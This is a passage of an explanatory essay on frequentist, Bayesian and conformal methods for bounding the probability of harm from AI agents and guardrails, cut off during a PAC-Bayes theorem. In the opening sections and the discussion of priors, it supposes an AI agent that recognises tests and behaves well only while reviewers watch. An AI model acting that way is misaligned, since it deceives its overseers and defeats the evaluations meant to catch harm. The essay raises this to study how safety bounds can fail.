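# Frequentist coverage guarantees as a basis for bounding harm from AI systems

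## What can a bound on the probability of harm rest on?

A harm bound is an upper limit on the probability, or on the expected size, of a specified harm. Safety engineers use such limits for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and some AI researchers now want them for AI systems. Deriving a bound from data always requires an assumption that connects the recorded cases to the case at hand, and statistical schools differ on which assumption to use. Bayesian statisticians assign probabilities to the possible explanations of the data beforehand, and their bounds depend on the true explanation having received some of that probability. Credal methods use a set of such assignments, and their bounds depend on the set containing a correct one. Frequentist statisticians offer coverage guarantees, which are guarantees that a procedure errs at most a stated fraction of the time over repeated draws of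 the data. Many of these are distribution-free, meaning that they hold whatever distribution produced the data, provided the sampling meets a condition, roughly that past cases resemble future ones.

Much of the demand for harm bounds comes from two research agendas. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a non-agentic predictor trained to explain observations and estimate probabilities, with no goals to pursue in the world. It has a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. One of its intended jobs is to serve as a guardrail that approves or blocks each action an AI agent proposes. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability fell within a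 tolerance that people had set. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider family of designs, which are the focus of the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects the outside world), a safety specification (a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which supplies a proof or a probabilistic bound to show that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

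Dalrymple and colleagues and Bengio all think ordinary testing is too weak to bound the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only in the same operating domain. The inference may fail if human drivers start to drive more aggressively around such cars. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio raises a worse possibility, that an AI system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. A coverage guarantee is a statistical inference from test results, so both objections apply to it.

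### Ten thousand labelled actions

A company has an AI agent that edits files, sends messages and makes payments. A guardrail screens each action the agent proposes. Human reviewers have labelled all 10,000 past actions in the company's log as harmful or not. Suppose first that they found no harmful actions. How high could the agent's true rate of harmful actions still be?

Call that rate $p$, and suppose that the actions are independent trials which all have the same $p$. The probability of a clean record of $n$ actions is then $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were 0.001, a clean record of 10,000 would have a probability of about 0.00005, so the company can more or less dismiss that value. If $p$ were 0.0001 the probability would be 0.37, and a clean record would be nothing odd. The 95% upper bound $U$ is the value at which the probability of a clean record has dropped to exactly 5%:

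$$(1-U)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For the company, $U$ is 0.0003, or one harmful action in about 3,300. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, describes its use under regulatory requirements for side effects that did not appear in a drug's trials. By the same rule, a million miles without a failure support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below three per million miles for the driverless car. A car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one, so the "probably" in Dalrymple and colleagues' example is fairly weak.

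This is the simplest case of a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. In general, the upper bound is the value of $p$ at which the probability of seeing no more harms than the reviewers saw is 5%. One harm in 10,000 raises the company's bound from 0.0003 to 0.00047, and ten harms raise it to 0.0017. Some researchers also want a lower limit, so they split the 5% between the two ends. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) does this, and its formula gives an upper bound of 0.00037 when there are no harms in 10,000.

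The familiar interval from introductory statistics, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, is useless here. With no harms, the estimate and the standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero. The Clopper-Pearson method avoids this problem by using exact binomial probabilities, and its coverage is at least 95% for every sample size and every true $p$. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of language-model evaluations, calls the interval exact but often conservative, meaning that its coverage can exceed 95%. In the running example, 10,000 actions with no harms give a bound of about 0.0003, and any harms would raise it. If the true rate is lower than that, the bound is always above the true rate, so coverage is 100%.

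The assumption of independent trials with one fixed $p$ is harder to satisfy. Nazeri and colleagues satisfy it by sampling a language model's answers to a single prompt repeatedly and having a classifier mark the harmful ones. Each answer is a fresh draw from the same model, so the trials are independent. They saw no harmful answers to their example prompt at a low sampling temperature and four at a higher one, so the bound holds only for the settings they sampled. *CORE-RL* (2026), a framework for testing control policies in simulation, resets the simulator to a fresh random state before every episode for the same reason. A company can't do this with a log of past actions, which may not be independent. One bad instruction may lead to forty harmful actions, and 10,000 routine actions for a single customer provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent trials. Also, $p$ is strictly the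 probability that reviewers would label an action harmful, so the bound leaves out any harm they overlook.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the procedure that produced the bound, so the calculation does not show that there is a 95% probability that the agent's harm rate is below 0.0003. If the company repeatedly collected a fresh 10,000 actions and computed $U$ each time, at least 95% of those values of $U$ would, in the long run, lie above the true $p$. In the one audit it carried out, 0.0003 either is above $p$ or is not. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, draw the same distinction between the confidence procedure, which is random because the data are, and the interval it produces on one occasion, which is a fixed pair of numbers. Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory in the 1930s, asked whether the stated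 probability applies to a particular interval once the sample has been drawn, and replied that the answer is "obviously in the negative".

A procedure can have its stated coverage and still produce uninformative bounds. Morey and colleagues show this with an interval that covers either every number or none, depending on which of two observations is larger. Similarly, a company could ignore its log, roll a twenty-sided die, and report a bound of 0 if the die shows a one and a bound of 1 otherwise. For any agent with a harm rate above zero, this procedure has 95% coverage. But a bound of 1 is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1, and a bound of 0 is false, so anyone who sees the reported number knows whether the bound holds. The Clopper-Pearson bound is far better because it uses the data and is usually low when $p$ is low, but 95% coverage does not require either property.

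Neyman justified confidence intervals as a guide to behaviour. People who act as if each interval were correct will be wrong in a known fraction of cases, but he did not claim that they should believe any particular interval. This guarantee could reasonably suit a body that audits hundreds of agents a year. An engineer deciding about one agent usually wants the probability that $p$ is below some level given that agent's record, and calculating it also requires a prior distribution over $p$.

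### Priors, posteriors and sets of them

A credible bound also requires a prior, the probabilities that someone gives to the hypotheses before seeing the data. For the company, the prior would spread probability over the possible harm rates of its agent. The posterior is the updated set of probabilities after seeing the data. It is calculated by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observed record under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results to sum to one. A 95% credible bound is the harm rate below which 95% of the posterior probability lies. Given the record and the prior, the probability that $p$ is below this bound is 95%, an interpretation that a confidence bound does not support.

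Two people can reason correctly from the same clean record and get different credible bounds because their priors differ. Someone at the company who starts out treating every harm rate between 0 and 1 as equally probable gets a bound of 0.0003, practically the same number as before. A colleague who has seen similar agents misbehave starts with a prior centred on a harm rate of about 1%, held as firmly as if she had seen ten harms in roughly a thousand actions (a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 1,000). Her bound is 0.0014, nearly five times higher.

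A prior can also cover hypotheses that are not about a single rate. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data. One of them has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. The safe choice is to rely on the member who predicts the highest probability of harm, after discounting members whose theories are implausible. The paper's Bayesian harm bound is based on this idea and depends on realisability, the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those considered and has a non-zero prior probability. In the running example, suppose that the agent behaves well only while reviewers are labelling its actions. If this hypothesis has zero prior probability, no amount of data will raise it. If it has some prior probability, a clean record still does not reduce its odds against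 the hypothesis that the agent is permanently harmless, because both fit the record perfectly. The same record reduces the odds of a steady harm rate of 0.001 against permanent harmlessness by a factor of more than 20,000. The binomial bound assumes one fixed $p$, and so assumes that the agent's harm rate will not change when the reviewers leave.

If the company has no good reason to prefer one colleague's prior to the other's, it can keep both. A credal set is a set of probability distributions, all treated as possible, and the upper probability of an event is the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives to it. After the clean record, the probability that the next action is harmful is about 0.0001 on the first prior and about 0.0009 on the second, so the upper probability is 0.0009. This is a bound on the probability itself, with no 95% confidence level attached, and it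 is as trustworthy as the claim that the set contains an adequate distribution. Adding a third, more pessimistic prior can only raise the bound or leave it unchanged.

### Exchangeability

Many distribution-free methods require only exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the cases, including the next one, is the same in any order. *Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of a large family of such methods, describes exchangeability as a relaxation of independent and identically distributed sampling. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. If the reviewers pick their 10,000 actions at random, without replacement, from an archive of 50,000, the picks are not independent because each one changes what remains, yet every order is equally probable. In the company's case, exchangeability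 means that if someone shuffled the 10,000 logged actions together with tomorrow's first one and removed the dates, nothing would indicate which was the newest. Updating the agent tonight would break exchangeability.

Exchangeability alone, without a prior or an assumption of independence, implies that the probability that 10,000 actions are all harmless and the next one is harmful is at most 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. There are 10,001 ways for exactly one of these 10,001 actions to be harmful. Under exchangeability they are all equally probable, and no two can happen together, so none has a probability above 1/10,001.

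This bound applies to the probability of the whole sequence, a clean record followed by a harmful action, calculated before anyone has seen the record. It does not limit the probability of harm once the record is known to be clean. Suppose exactly one of 10,001 actions is harmful and the actions are in random order. The sequence is exchangeable and the bound of 1/10,001 holds. But if the first 10,000 actions are harmless, the last one is certain to be harmful.

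### Averages and particular cases

A marginal guarantee holds on average over all cases, while a conditional guarantee holds for a particular context or group of contexts. The company's bound of 0.0003 is marginal over the kinds of action its agent takes. Suppose that three actions in a thousand are payments, that one payment in ten is harmful, and that file edits and messages never are. The overall harm rate is then 0.0003, equal to the bound. The log would contain about 30 payments, and the chance that all 30 were harmless is about 4%, so a clean record is unlikely but plausible. A customer whose payment the agent is about to make would face a 10% risk of harm, which they could not infer from the marginal bound.

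Marginal guarantees often also average over the calibration set, the past cases with known outcomes used to set a threshold. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The threshold is a single past score, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and an alarm goes off whenever a new score from the same distribution exceeds it. Over many repetitions of both draws, the false-alarm rate is 50%, as designed. But if the past score happened to be 0.1, the rate for everyone subject to that threshold is 90%. With thousands of calibration cases, the false-alarm rate varies much less from one calibration set to another, but it still varies.

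### Looking more than once

The binomial bound also assumes that the company fixed the number of actions in advance. Mandap and colleagues note that an audit that stops when the results look good needs a different, sequential procedure. A company that recomputes its bound after every action and reports the lowest value will generally be wrong more than 5% of the time.

The standard repair is Ville's inequality, published in 1939. Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy (2025), in *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds*, write that essentially all methods which stay valid at every moment depend on it. In words: a non-negative process that does not grow in expectation ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value with probability at most $\delta$. In symbols, if $M_n \ge 0$ and $\mathbb{E}[M_{n+1} \mid \text{the past}] \le M_n$ at every step, with a fixed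 starting value $M_0 > 0$, then

$$\mathbb{P}\left(\text{there is an } n \text{ with } M_n \ge \frac{M_0}{\delta}\right) \le \delta.$$

Markov's inequality, an older result, gives the same limit for a single moment chosen in advance, while Ville's inequality gives it for all moments at once. Bengio and colleagues, who use Ville's inequality to prove their Bayesian harm bound, explain it with a share price. If nobody can expect to profit by holding the share, the probability that its price ever rises by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. Otherwise, a person could buy the share, wait for that rise, sell, and profit on average.

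The company can build such a process from its own log by betting against the claim that the harm rate is at least $q$. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies the stake by $1/(1-q)$ after each harmless action, and loses the whole stake after a harmful one. If the harm rate is $q$ or more, the stake does not grow in expectation, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. With $q$ = 0.0003, it reaches 20 after 9,985 harmless actions in a row. This is the same calculation as the rule of three, since the stake passes 20 exactly when $(1-q)^n$ falls below 0.05, but the company may now check after every action and stop when it likes.

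However, it is not allowed to restart with a stake of 1 after a harm and ignore the first attempt. A company that expects occasional harms can risk only half its stake on each action. The stake then takes about 20,000 harmless actions to reach 20, twice as many as before. A single harm halves the stake, and winning that back takes about 4,600 more harmless actions.

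## How does conformal risk control turn reviewed cases into a bound?

The Clopper-Pearson method gives an upper limit on the harm rate of a fixed agent. A company with a guardrail usually starts instead with a harm rate it can accept, say 1%, and needs to find out how strict the guardrail must be to stay below it. Conformal risk control finds the required strictness using a calibration set and the assumption of exchangeability. It grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. The idea is easier to understand in that older method.

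### Split conformal prediction

Suppose the company has a model that forecasts the computing bill for each task it gives its agent. The company wants an interval around each forecast that contains the true bill at least 90% of the time. It takes 99 finished tasks that the model was not trained on and records the gap between the forecast and the bill for each one. The 90th smallest gap is, say, 12 dollars, so the interval for the next task is the forecast plus or minus 12 dollars.

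If the 99 old tasks and the new one are exchangeable, the new task's error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 in the combined list. Ignoring ties, the interval contains the true bill exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100.

The general method replaces the error with any score $s(x, y)$ that measures how badly an outcome $y$ fits the model's prediction for the case $x$. For $n$ calibration cases and a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, let $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest calibration score. The prediction set for a new case contains every outcome with a score of at most $\hat q$, and the rank argument gives

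$$\mathbb{P}\big(s(X_{n+1}, Y_{n+1}) \le \hat q\big) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

Ties can only raise the coverage. Without them, it exceeds $1-\alpha$ by less than $1/(n+1)$.

The argument makes no assumption about the model's quality. A poor forecaster has large errors, so it gets wide intervals, but these still cover the true bill 90% of the time. "Split" refers to separating the training data from the calibration data. If the model had trained on the 99 tasks, its errors on them would probably be smaller than its error on a new task, and the ranks would no longer be equally likely. The original method, full conformal prediction, needs no split, but Zhou and colleagues point out that it generally has to refit the model for every outcome the new case might have.

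With only eight finished tasks, $k$ would be 9, but there is no ninth smallest error among eight, so the method has to return an infinitely wide interval. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a standard tutorial, handles this case by letting the prediction set contain every possible outcome. The coverage guarantee then holds but is uninformative, which happens whenever $\alpha$ is below $1/(n+1)$.

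### From coverage to risk

An interval either contains the true bill or misses it, but many harms come in degrees. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from missed outcomes to any loss that has an upper limit and does not rise as the procedure becomes stricter. Let $\lambda$ be the strictness of the procedure, $L_i(\lambda)$ the loss on case $i$ at that strictness, and $B$ the largest possible loss. For a target $\alpha$, the algorithm picks the least strict setting that passes a test on the calibration cases:

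$$\hat\lambda = \inf\left\{\lambda : \frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}.$$

This is nearly the average calibration loss. The extra $B$ in the numerator stands for the new case, whose loss nobody has seen yet, and the algorithm assumes the worst about it. If no setting passes, the algorithm uses the strictest one, which must have a loss of at most $\alpha$ on every case. For a guardrail, the strictest setting blocks everything. The theorem is that, if the $n$ calibration cases and the new one are exchangeable,

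$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big] \le \alpha.$$

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied this to agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. A model scores the risk of each action the agent proposes. The phone carries out low-scoring actions, and a second model reviews the rest and recommends asking the user, reconsidering or aborting. The company from the previous section could do much the same with a guardrail that gives each action a risk score between 0 and 1 and approves the action if the score is below a threshold. The loss is 1 if the guardrail approves a harmful action and 0 otherwise.

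Suppose a company has 1,000 labelled actions, 50 of them harmful, and a target of 0.01. The test requires the number of approved harmful actions, plus one, to be at most 0.01 × 1,001 = 10.01, so the guardrail may approve at most nine of the 50. The company sorts the 50 by risk score and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If the scores are good, nearly all the harmless actions fall below the threshold, and the agent can keep working. If the scores are no better than random, the guardrail blocks about four fifths of harmless and harmful actions alike.

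The loss could also be an amount of money. If no action can cost more than 10,000 dollars and the company accepts an average of 50 dollars per proposed action, the approved actions among the 1,000 may have cost at most 50 × 1,001 − 10,000 = 40,050 dollars in total. Without a maximum possible loss, there is no $B$ to add and the method gives no bound. A company that wants to limit several kinds of harm can calibrate a threshold for each and use the strictest. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this controls all of them.

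### The smallest target a calibration set can support

Even if the guardrail approves no harmful calibration action, the left side of the test is still $B/(n+1)$. A target below that fails at every setting, and the algorithm blocks everything. So the target is attainable without blocking everything only if

$$n + 1 \ge \frac{B}{\alpha}.$$

For a yes-or-no loss, a target of 0.01 needs at least 99 reviewed cases, 0.001 needs 999, and one in a million needs 999,999. The company's log of 10,000 actions could support a target of 0.0001, but only with a threshold so low that the guardrail approves none of the harmful actions in the log. In the money example, the minimum is 199 cases, and it would be 19,999 if a single action could cost a million dollars.

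The floor depends on the number of relevant cases, which can be a small fraction of the log. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a separate threshold for each kind of field in an agent's tool calls, such as a password or the recipient of a message. Depending on the language model, it had 145 to 531 calibration fields for recipients and similar targets, which gives floors of 0.2% to 0.7% and makes a 1% target possible. For credentials it had 0 to 22, and the floors, averaged over 20 random splits of the data, ranged from 6.7% to 63.6% across models. No detector, however accurate, could have made a separate 1% target possible for credentials, so the method pools the rarest kinds of field into one group.

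### Why the bound holds

The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues compares the algorithm with an imaginary one that has access to the new case's loss. The imaginary algorithm picks the least strict setting $\lambda'$ at which $\hat R_{n+1}(\lambda)$, the average loss over all $n+1$ cases including the new one, is at most $\alpha$.

1. The real algorithm is at least as strict as the imaginary one. It adds $B$ where the imaginary one adds the new case's true loss, which cannot be larger than $B$. So every setting that passes the real test also passes the imaginary one, and $\lambda' \le \hat\lambda$.
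2. Losses do not rise with strictness, so the new case's loss at $\hat\lambda$ is at most its loss at $\lambda'$.
3. The choice of $\lambda'$ depends on the pool of $n+1$ cases but not on their order. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any member of the pool. Its expected loss at $\lambda'$, given the pool, is therefore the pool's average loss, which is at most $\alpha$ by the choice of $\lambda'$.
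4. This is true of every pool, so it is also true on average over pools.

The guardrail approves a harmful new action only if the action is among the ten lowest-scoring harmful actions in the pool of 1,001. If the pool has at least ten harmful actions and no ties, the probability that the new action is one of those ten is 10/1,001, or about 0.00999.

A bound could also be valid and much too cautious. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that theirs is not, if the cases are independent draws from one distribution, the losses are not negative, and no particular setting has a positive probability of being the point where a case's loss jumps. Under these conditions,

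$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big] \ge \alpha - \frac{2B}{n+1}.$$

The proof uses a slightly stricter hypothetical algorithm, which uses the whole pool and still adds $B/(n+1)$. Because no two cases jump at the same setting, the pool's average loss changes by at most $B/(n+1)$ at each jump, so this algorithm stops within $B/(n+1)$ of its limit. That gap and the added $B/(n+1)$ make up the $2B/(n+1)$. The proof also needs the loosest setting to be too loose, an assumption the theorem doesn't state, because an agent that never does harm has zero risk at every threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses that come arbitrarily close to the lower bound, so the factor of 2 can't be reduced in general. For yes-or-no losses, the older theory of conformal prediction gives a factor of 1.

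*Conformal Risk Control* tests the algorithm on four tasks. For each task, it randomly splits one pool of data into calibration and test cases 1,000 times. In the medical task, a model marks the pixels of an image that belong to a gut polyp, a growth that can become a tumour, and the loss is the share of the polyp's pixels that the model misses.

| Task | Loss | Calibration cases | Target | Mean risk | Standard deviation |
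|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding polyps in gut images | Share of polyp pixels missed | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0987 | 0.0114 |
| Naming the objects in a photograph | Share of object classes missed | 4,000 | 0.1 | 0.0996 | 0.0052 |
| Classifying an image within a tree of categories | Distance from the true category in the tree | 30,000 | 0.05 | 0.0499 | 0.0011 |
| Answering questions | One minus the best word-overlap score | 2,500 | 0.3 | 0.2996 | 0.0150 |

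For the polyps, the two theorems together allow a mean between 0.0980 and 0.1, and the observed mean is 0.0987. The experiments are a good check on the arithmetic and on how close the method gets to its limit, but a weak check on exchangeability, because randomly splitting one pool makes the cases exchangeable by construction. A company that calibrates on last month's log and deploys today has no random split to make its cases exchangeable.

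### Approved and harmful, or harmful once approved?

The company's bound limits the probability that a proposed action is both harmful and approved by the guardrail. A user who sees an approved action would more naturally want to know the probability that it is harmful. These two probabilities can be very different. Suppose the scores are poor and the threshold at the tenth-lowest harmful score lets through only 50 of the 1,000 calibration actions, nine of which are harmful. The joint risk is 0.9%, which meets the target, but 18% of the approved actions are harmful.

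The conditional and joint risks are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues write that a user who chooses a target of 0.01 will see harm, on average, in at most 1% of "autonomous actions". If these are the actions the phone carries out without asking, the 1% refers to the conditional risk, but their formula bounds the joint risk.

Bayat and Jungers (2026), in *NL2RCtrl*, state that their bound is joint. Their system turns a written requirement for a vehicle, such as never entering a certain region, into a controller. It has a language model translate the requirement into a formal specification ten times, groups the translations that mean the same thing, and combines the most frequent groups into one specification that satisfies all of them. It then builds a controller that provably meets this specification, or abstains if it can't. The loss is 1 if the system issues a controller whose specification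 does not guarantee what the user intended. Conformal risk control chooses how many groups to combine.

They calibrated on 300 specifications and tested on 826 others. At a target of 0.15, the algorithm combined three groups, the risk on the test cases was 13.49%, and the system issued a controller for 84.55% of the requirements. A single translation by the language model, with no calibration, had a risk of 22.68% and led to a controller 88.54% of the time. So the calibration removed about two fifths of the errors and cost four percentage points of output, which is a good trade. But dividing 13.49 by 84.55 gives 16.0%, so the share of faulty controllers among those issued was above 15% although the joint risk was below it. (Some of these controllers may still do what the user wanted, since the loss counts a controller as faulty whenever its specification fails to guarantee it.)

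At a target of 0.10, the system abstained every time because the translations were not good enough, however many groups it combined. The calibration set was large enough for that target, since the floor for 300 cases is 0.0033. Bayat and Jungers report the issuance rate next to the risk because a system can meet a harm bound by doing nothing, which could also happen with the company's guardrail.

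### Why the loss must fall as the guardrail tightens

Running the algorithm directly on the conditional risk fails because that risk can rise as the threshold tightens. If a guardrail approves 100 actions and two are harmful, the conditional risk is 2%. A slightly lower threshold might block 50 of the harmless actions and neither of the harmful ones, raising the risk to 4%.

The same can happen to the loss on a single case. Suppose the company counts each whole task as one case, and the agent moves a customer's money in two actions, a withdrawal with a risk score of 0.2 and a deposit with a score of 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 approves both, and nobody loses anything. A threshold of 0.3 approves the withdrawal but blocks the deposit.

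Step 2 of the proof requires that losses never rise as the setting gets stricter, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give a counterexample that shows how badly the algorithm can fail otherwise. It has many settings, and at each one except the strictest, the loss on each case is 1 or 0 by an independent toss of a biased coin. These settings are equally risky, but some look better by luck. Take fair coins, 20 calibration cases and a target of 0.1, which permits one loss among the 20. The probability that a given setting has at most one loss is 21 in 1,048,576, or about 1 in 50,000. With a million settings, about 20 will pass the test, and the algorithm will choose one of them, where the true risk is 0.5. With enough settings and a coin that nearly always comes up 1, the risk can be arbitrarily close to $B$, whatever the target.

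Monotone losses prevent this kind of cherry-picking because a setting can't do well by luck while all the stricter settings do badly. When a loss isn't monotone, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any stricter one. The new loss is monotone, so the guarantee holds again. In the coin example, the new loss is 1 almost everywhere and the algorithm chooses the strictest setting, so the replacement is useful only if the original loss was nearly monotone.

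### One calibration set or many

The expectation in the theorem averages over calibration sets as well as new actions, but the company calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold. If the agent's harm rate without a guardrail is well above 1% and the actions are independent, the true risk at the company's threshold varies across calibration sets, with a mean of 0.00999 and a standard deviation of about 0.003. It is above 0.01 for about 46% of calibration sets. Similarly, the measured risk in the polyp experiment had a mean of 0.0987 and a standard deviation of 0.0114, so it was probably above 0.1 in nearly half of the splits, although some of that spread comes from the limited number of test images.

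Two earlier methods offer control with high probability instead. The user chooses a second number $\delta$, and the method guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration data, the true risk at the chosen setting is at most $\alpha$. Bates and colleagues introduced one of them, risk-controlling prediction sets, in 2021. It starts from the strictest setting, loosens it step by step, computes an upper confidence bound on the risk at each step, and stops before the bound passes the target. If the company uses the Clopper-Pearson bound at 95% confidence, four approved harmful actions in 1,000 give an upper bound of 0.0091, and five give 0.0105. So the guardrail may approve four harmful calibration actions instead of nine.

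Monotone losses also keep the 95% guarantee valid when the procedure tries many thresholds. The procedure makes a mistake only if it goes past the loosest threshold at which the true risk is still acceptable. To do so, it must have computed too low a bound at that threshold, which happens at most 5% of the time. When it does happen, the method doesn't limit how far the risk may exceed the target.

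Learn then Test, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in the same year, drops the requirement of monotone losses. For each setting, it tests the hypothesis that the risk is above the target, using the calibration data and correcting for the number of tests. The user can then pick any setting for which the hypothesis was rejected. The correction can make the tests much stricter. If the company tests 100 thresholds and divides its 5% chance of error equally among them, a threshold passes only if the guardrail approves at most one harmful action in 1,000. The company can avoid the correction by fixing the order of the tests in advance and stopping at the first failure.

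This kind of test is useful when there is no threshold to adjust. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) covers guardrails made of a general-purpose language model and a written instruction. Such a guardrail may give no score, which leaves only the instruction to adjust, and instructions are not ordered by strictness. The paper proposes optimising the instruction and then certifying the result with distribution-free risk control at a stated confidence.

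Learn then Test can also bound the conditional risk. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes this for selective error, the error rate among the cases a system does not decline, and adds that the guarantee applies only to the configuration that was calibrated and requires enough cases. Here only approved actions count as cases. To show at 95% confidence that at most 1% of approved actions are harmful, the company needs 299 approved actions, none of them harmful. If the guardrail approves 5% of actions, that takes about 6,000 reviewed actions. A set of 1,000 would contain 50 approved actions, which could at best support a limit of 5.8%.

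Several recent papers try to control the conditional risk in expectation. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) explicitly targets the risk among accepted cases. This is difficult because the number of accepted cases is random and appears in the denominator of that risk. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes an existing selective method that avoids the random denominator by setting its cutoff at a population quantile, which a company could only estimate. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) instead uses e-values, which are non-negative statistics with an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The stake in the company's betting game from the previous section is an e-value at any fixed time.

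### Spending the unused budget

Bai and Ramdas (2026) also use e-values to improve conformal risk control itself, in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*. The algorithm's risk is often below its target $\alpha$, and the gap can be calculated. For any pool of $n+1$ cases, one can hold out each case in turn, calibrate on the other $n$, and record the loss on the held-out case. Bai and Ramdas prove that a calibration rule that ignores the order of the cases is valid for every exchangeable distribution if and only if these losses add up to at most $(n+1)\alpha$ for every possible pool. If they add up to less, the difference is unused risk budget.

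Each held-out loss divided by $\alpha$ is an e-value for its pool, and its expected value is below 1 when some of the budget is unused. Bai and Ramdas use a step called recertification to raise the e-values until their expected value is exactly 1. The simplest version shares the unused budget equally among the $n+1$ cases. The new rule picks the least strict setting at which, for every outcome the new case might have, the loss exceeds the old rule's loss by no more than the resulting pool's share. This rule is never stricter than conformal risk control on any calibration set, the guarantee still holds, and the step can be repeated.

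In their smallest example, high-loss cases have a loss of $1-\lambda$ at strictness $\lambda$, and low-loss cases have half that. The target is 0.5, and there are two calibration cases, both low-loss. Conformal risk control requires $(1-\lambda) + 1 \le 1.5$, so it chooses a strictness of 0.5. An intermediate version by Yeh and colleagues replaces the added 1 with the largest loss possible at each setting, $1-\lambda$, and chooses 0.25. One round of recertification lowers this further. In a pool of one high-loss and two low-loss cases, the held-out losses are 0.75, 0.3 and 0.3, which total 0.15 less than the budget of 1.5. Splitting that 0.15 equally allows each case 0.05 more loss, so the strictness can fall to 0.2. Further rounds bring it down towards 0.125, and at that limit no valid rule is at least as lenient on every calibration set and more lenient on some.

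In an image-classification experiment with 50 calibration images and a target of 15%, averaged over 300 random splits, conformal risk control had a risk of 14.21% and produced sets averaging 10.77 labels. After 500 rounds of recertification, the risk was 14.95% and the sets averaged 8.92 labels. At a target of 2%, recertification raised the risk from 1.22% to 1.81%. These gains come from small calibration sets, where the possible waste of $2B/(n+1)$ is large. With 1,000 cases and a yes-or-no loss, there is little left to recover, and recertification would leave the company's threshold unchanged. Loosening it at all would raise the loss on some possible harmful action from 0 to 1, and an equal share of the unused budget is too small to allow that because it can never exceed the target of 0.01.

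## What does PAC-Bayes guarantee when its prior may be wrong?

Conformal risk control adjusts only the threshold, and the guardrail's risk scores must come from data outside the calibration set. A company with few reviewed actions would rather use all of them both to train or choose the guardrail and to bound its risk. Reusing the data without a correction gives a bound that is too low, because the chosen guardrail probably did well partly by luck on those actions. PAC-Bayes bounds correct for this. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the measured risk is close to the true risk with high probability. The Bayesian part is a prior, which assigns weights to the candidate guardrails. Shawe-Taylor, Williamson and McAllester developed the first versions in the late 1990s.

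### The theorem

Suppose the company has $n$ reviewed actions, drawn independently from one distribution, and a set of candidate guardrails. A guardrail's loss on an action is 1 if it approves a harmful action and 0 otherwise, although any loss between 0 and 1 would work. Before looking at the actions, the company fixes a prior $P$, which gives each candidate a weight. After looking, it chooses a second set of weights, the posterior $Q$, by any method, not necessarily Bayes' rule. $Q$ may put all its weight on one guardrail or spread it over several.

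Let $\hat R(Q)$ be the average loss on the $n$ actions and $R(Q)$ the true risk, both averaged over the guardrails with the weights in $Q$. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, proves that if $n$ is at least 8, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the actions, every $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n}.$$

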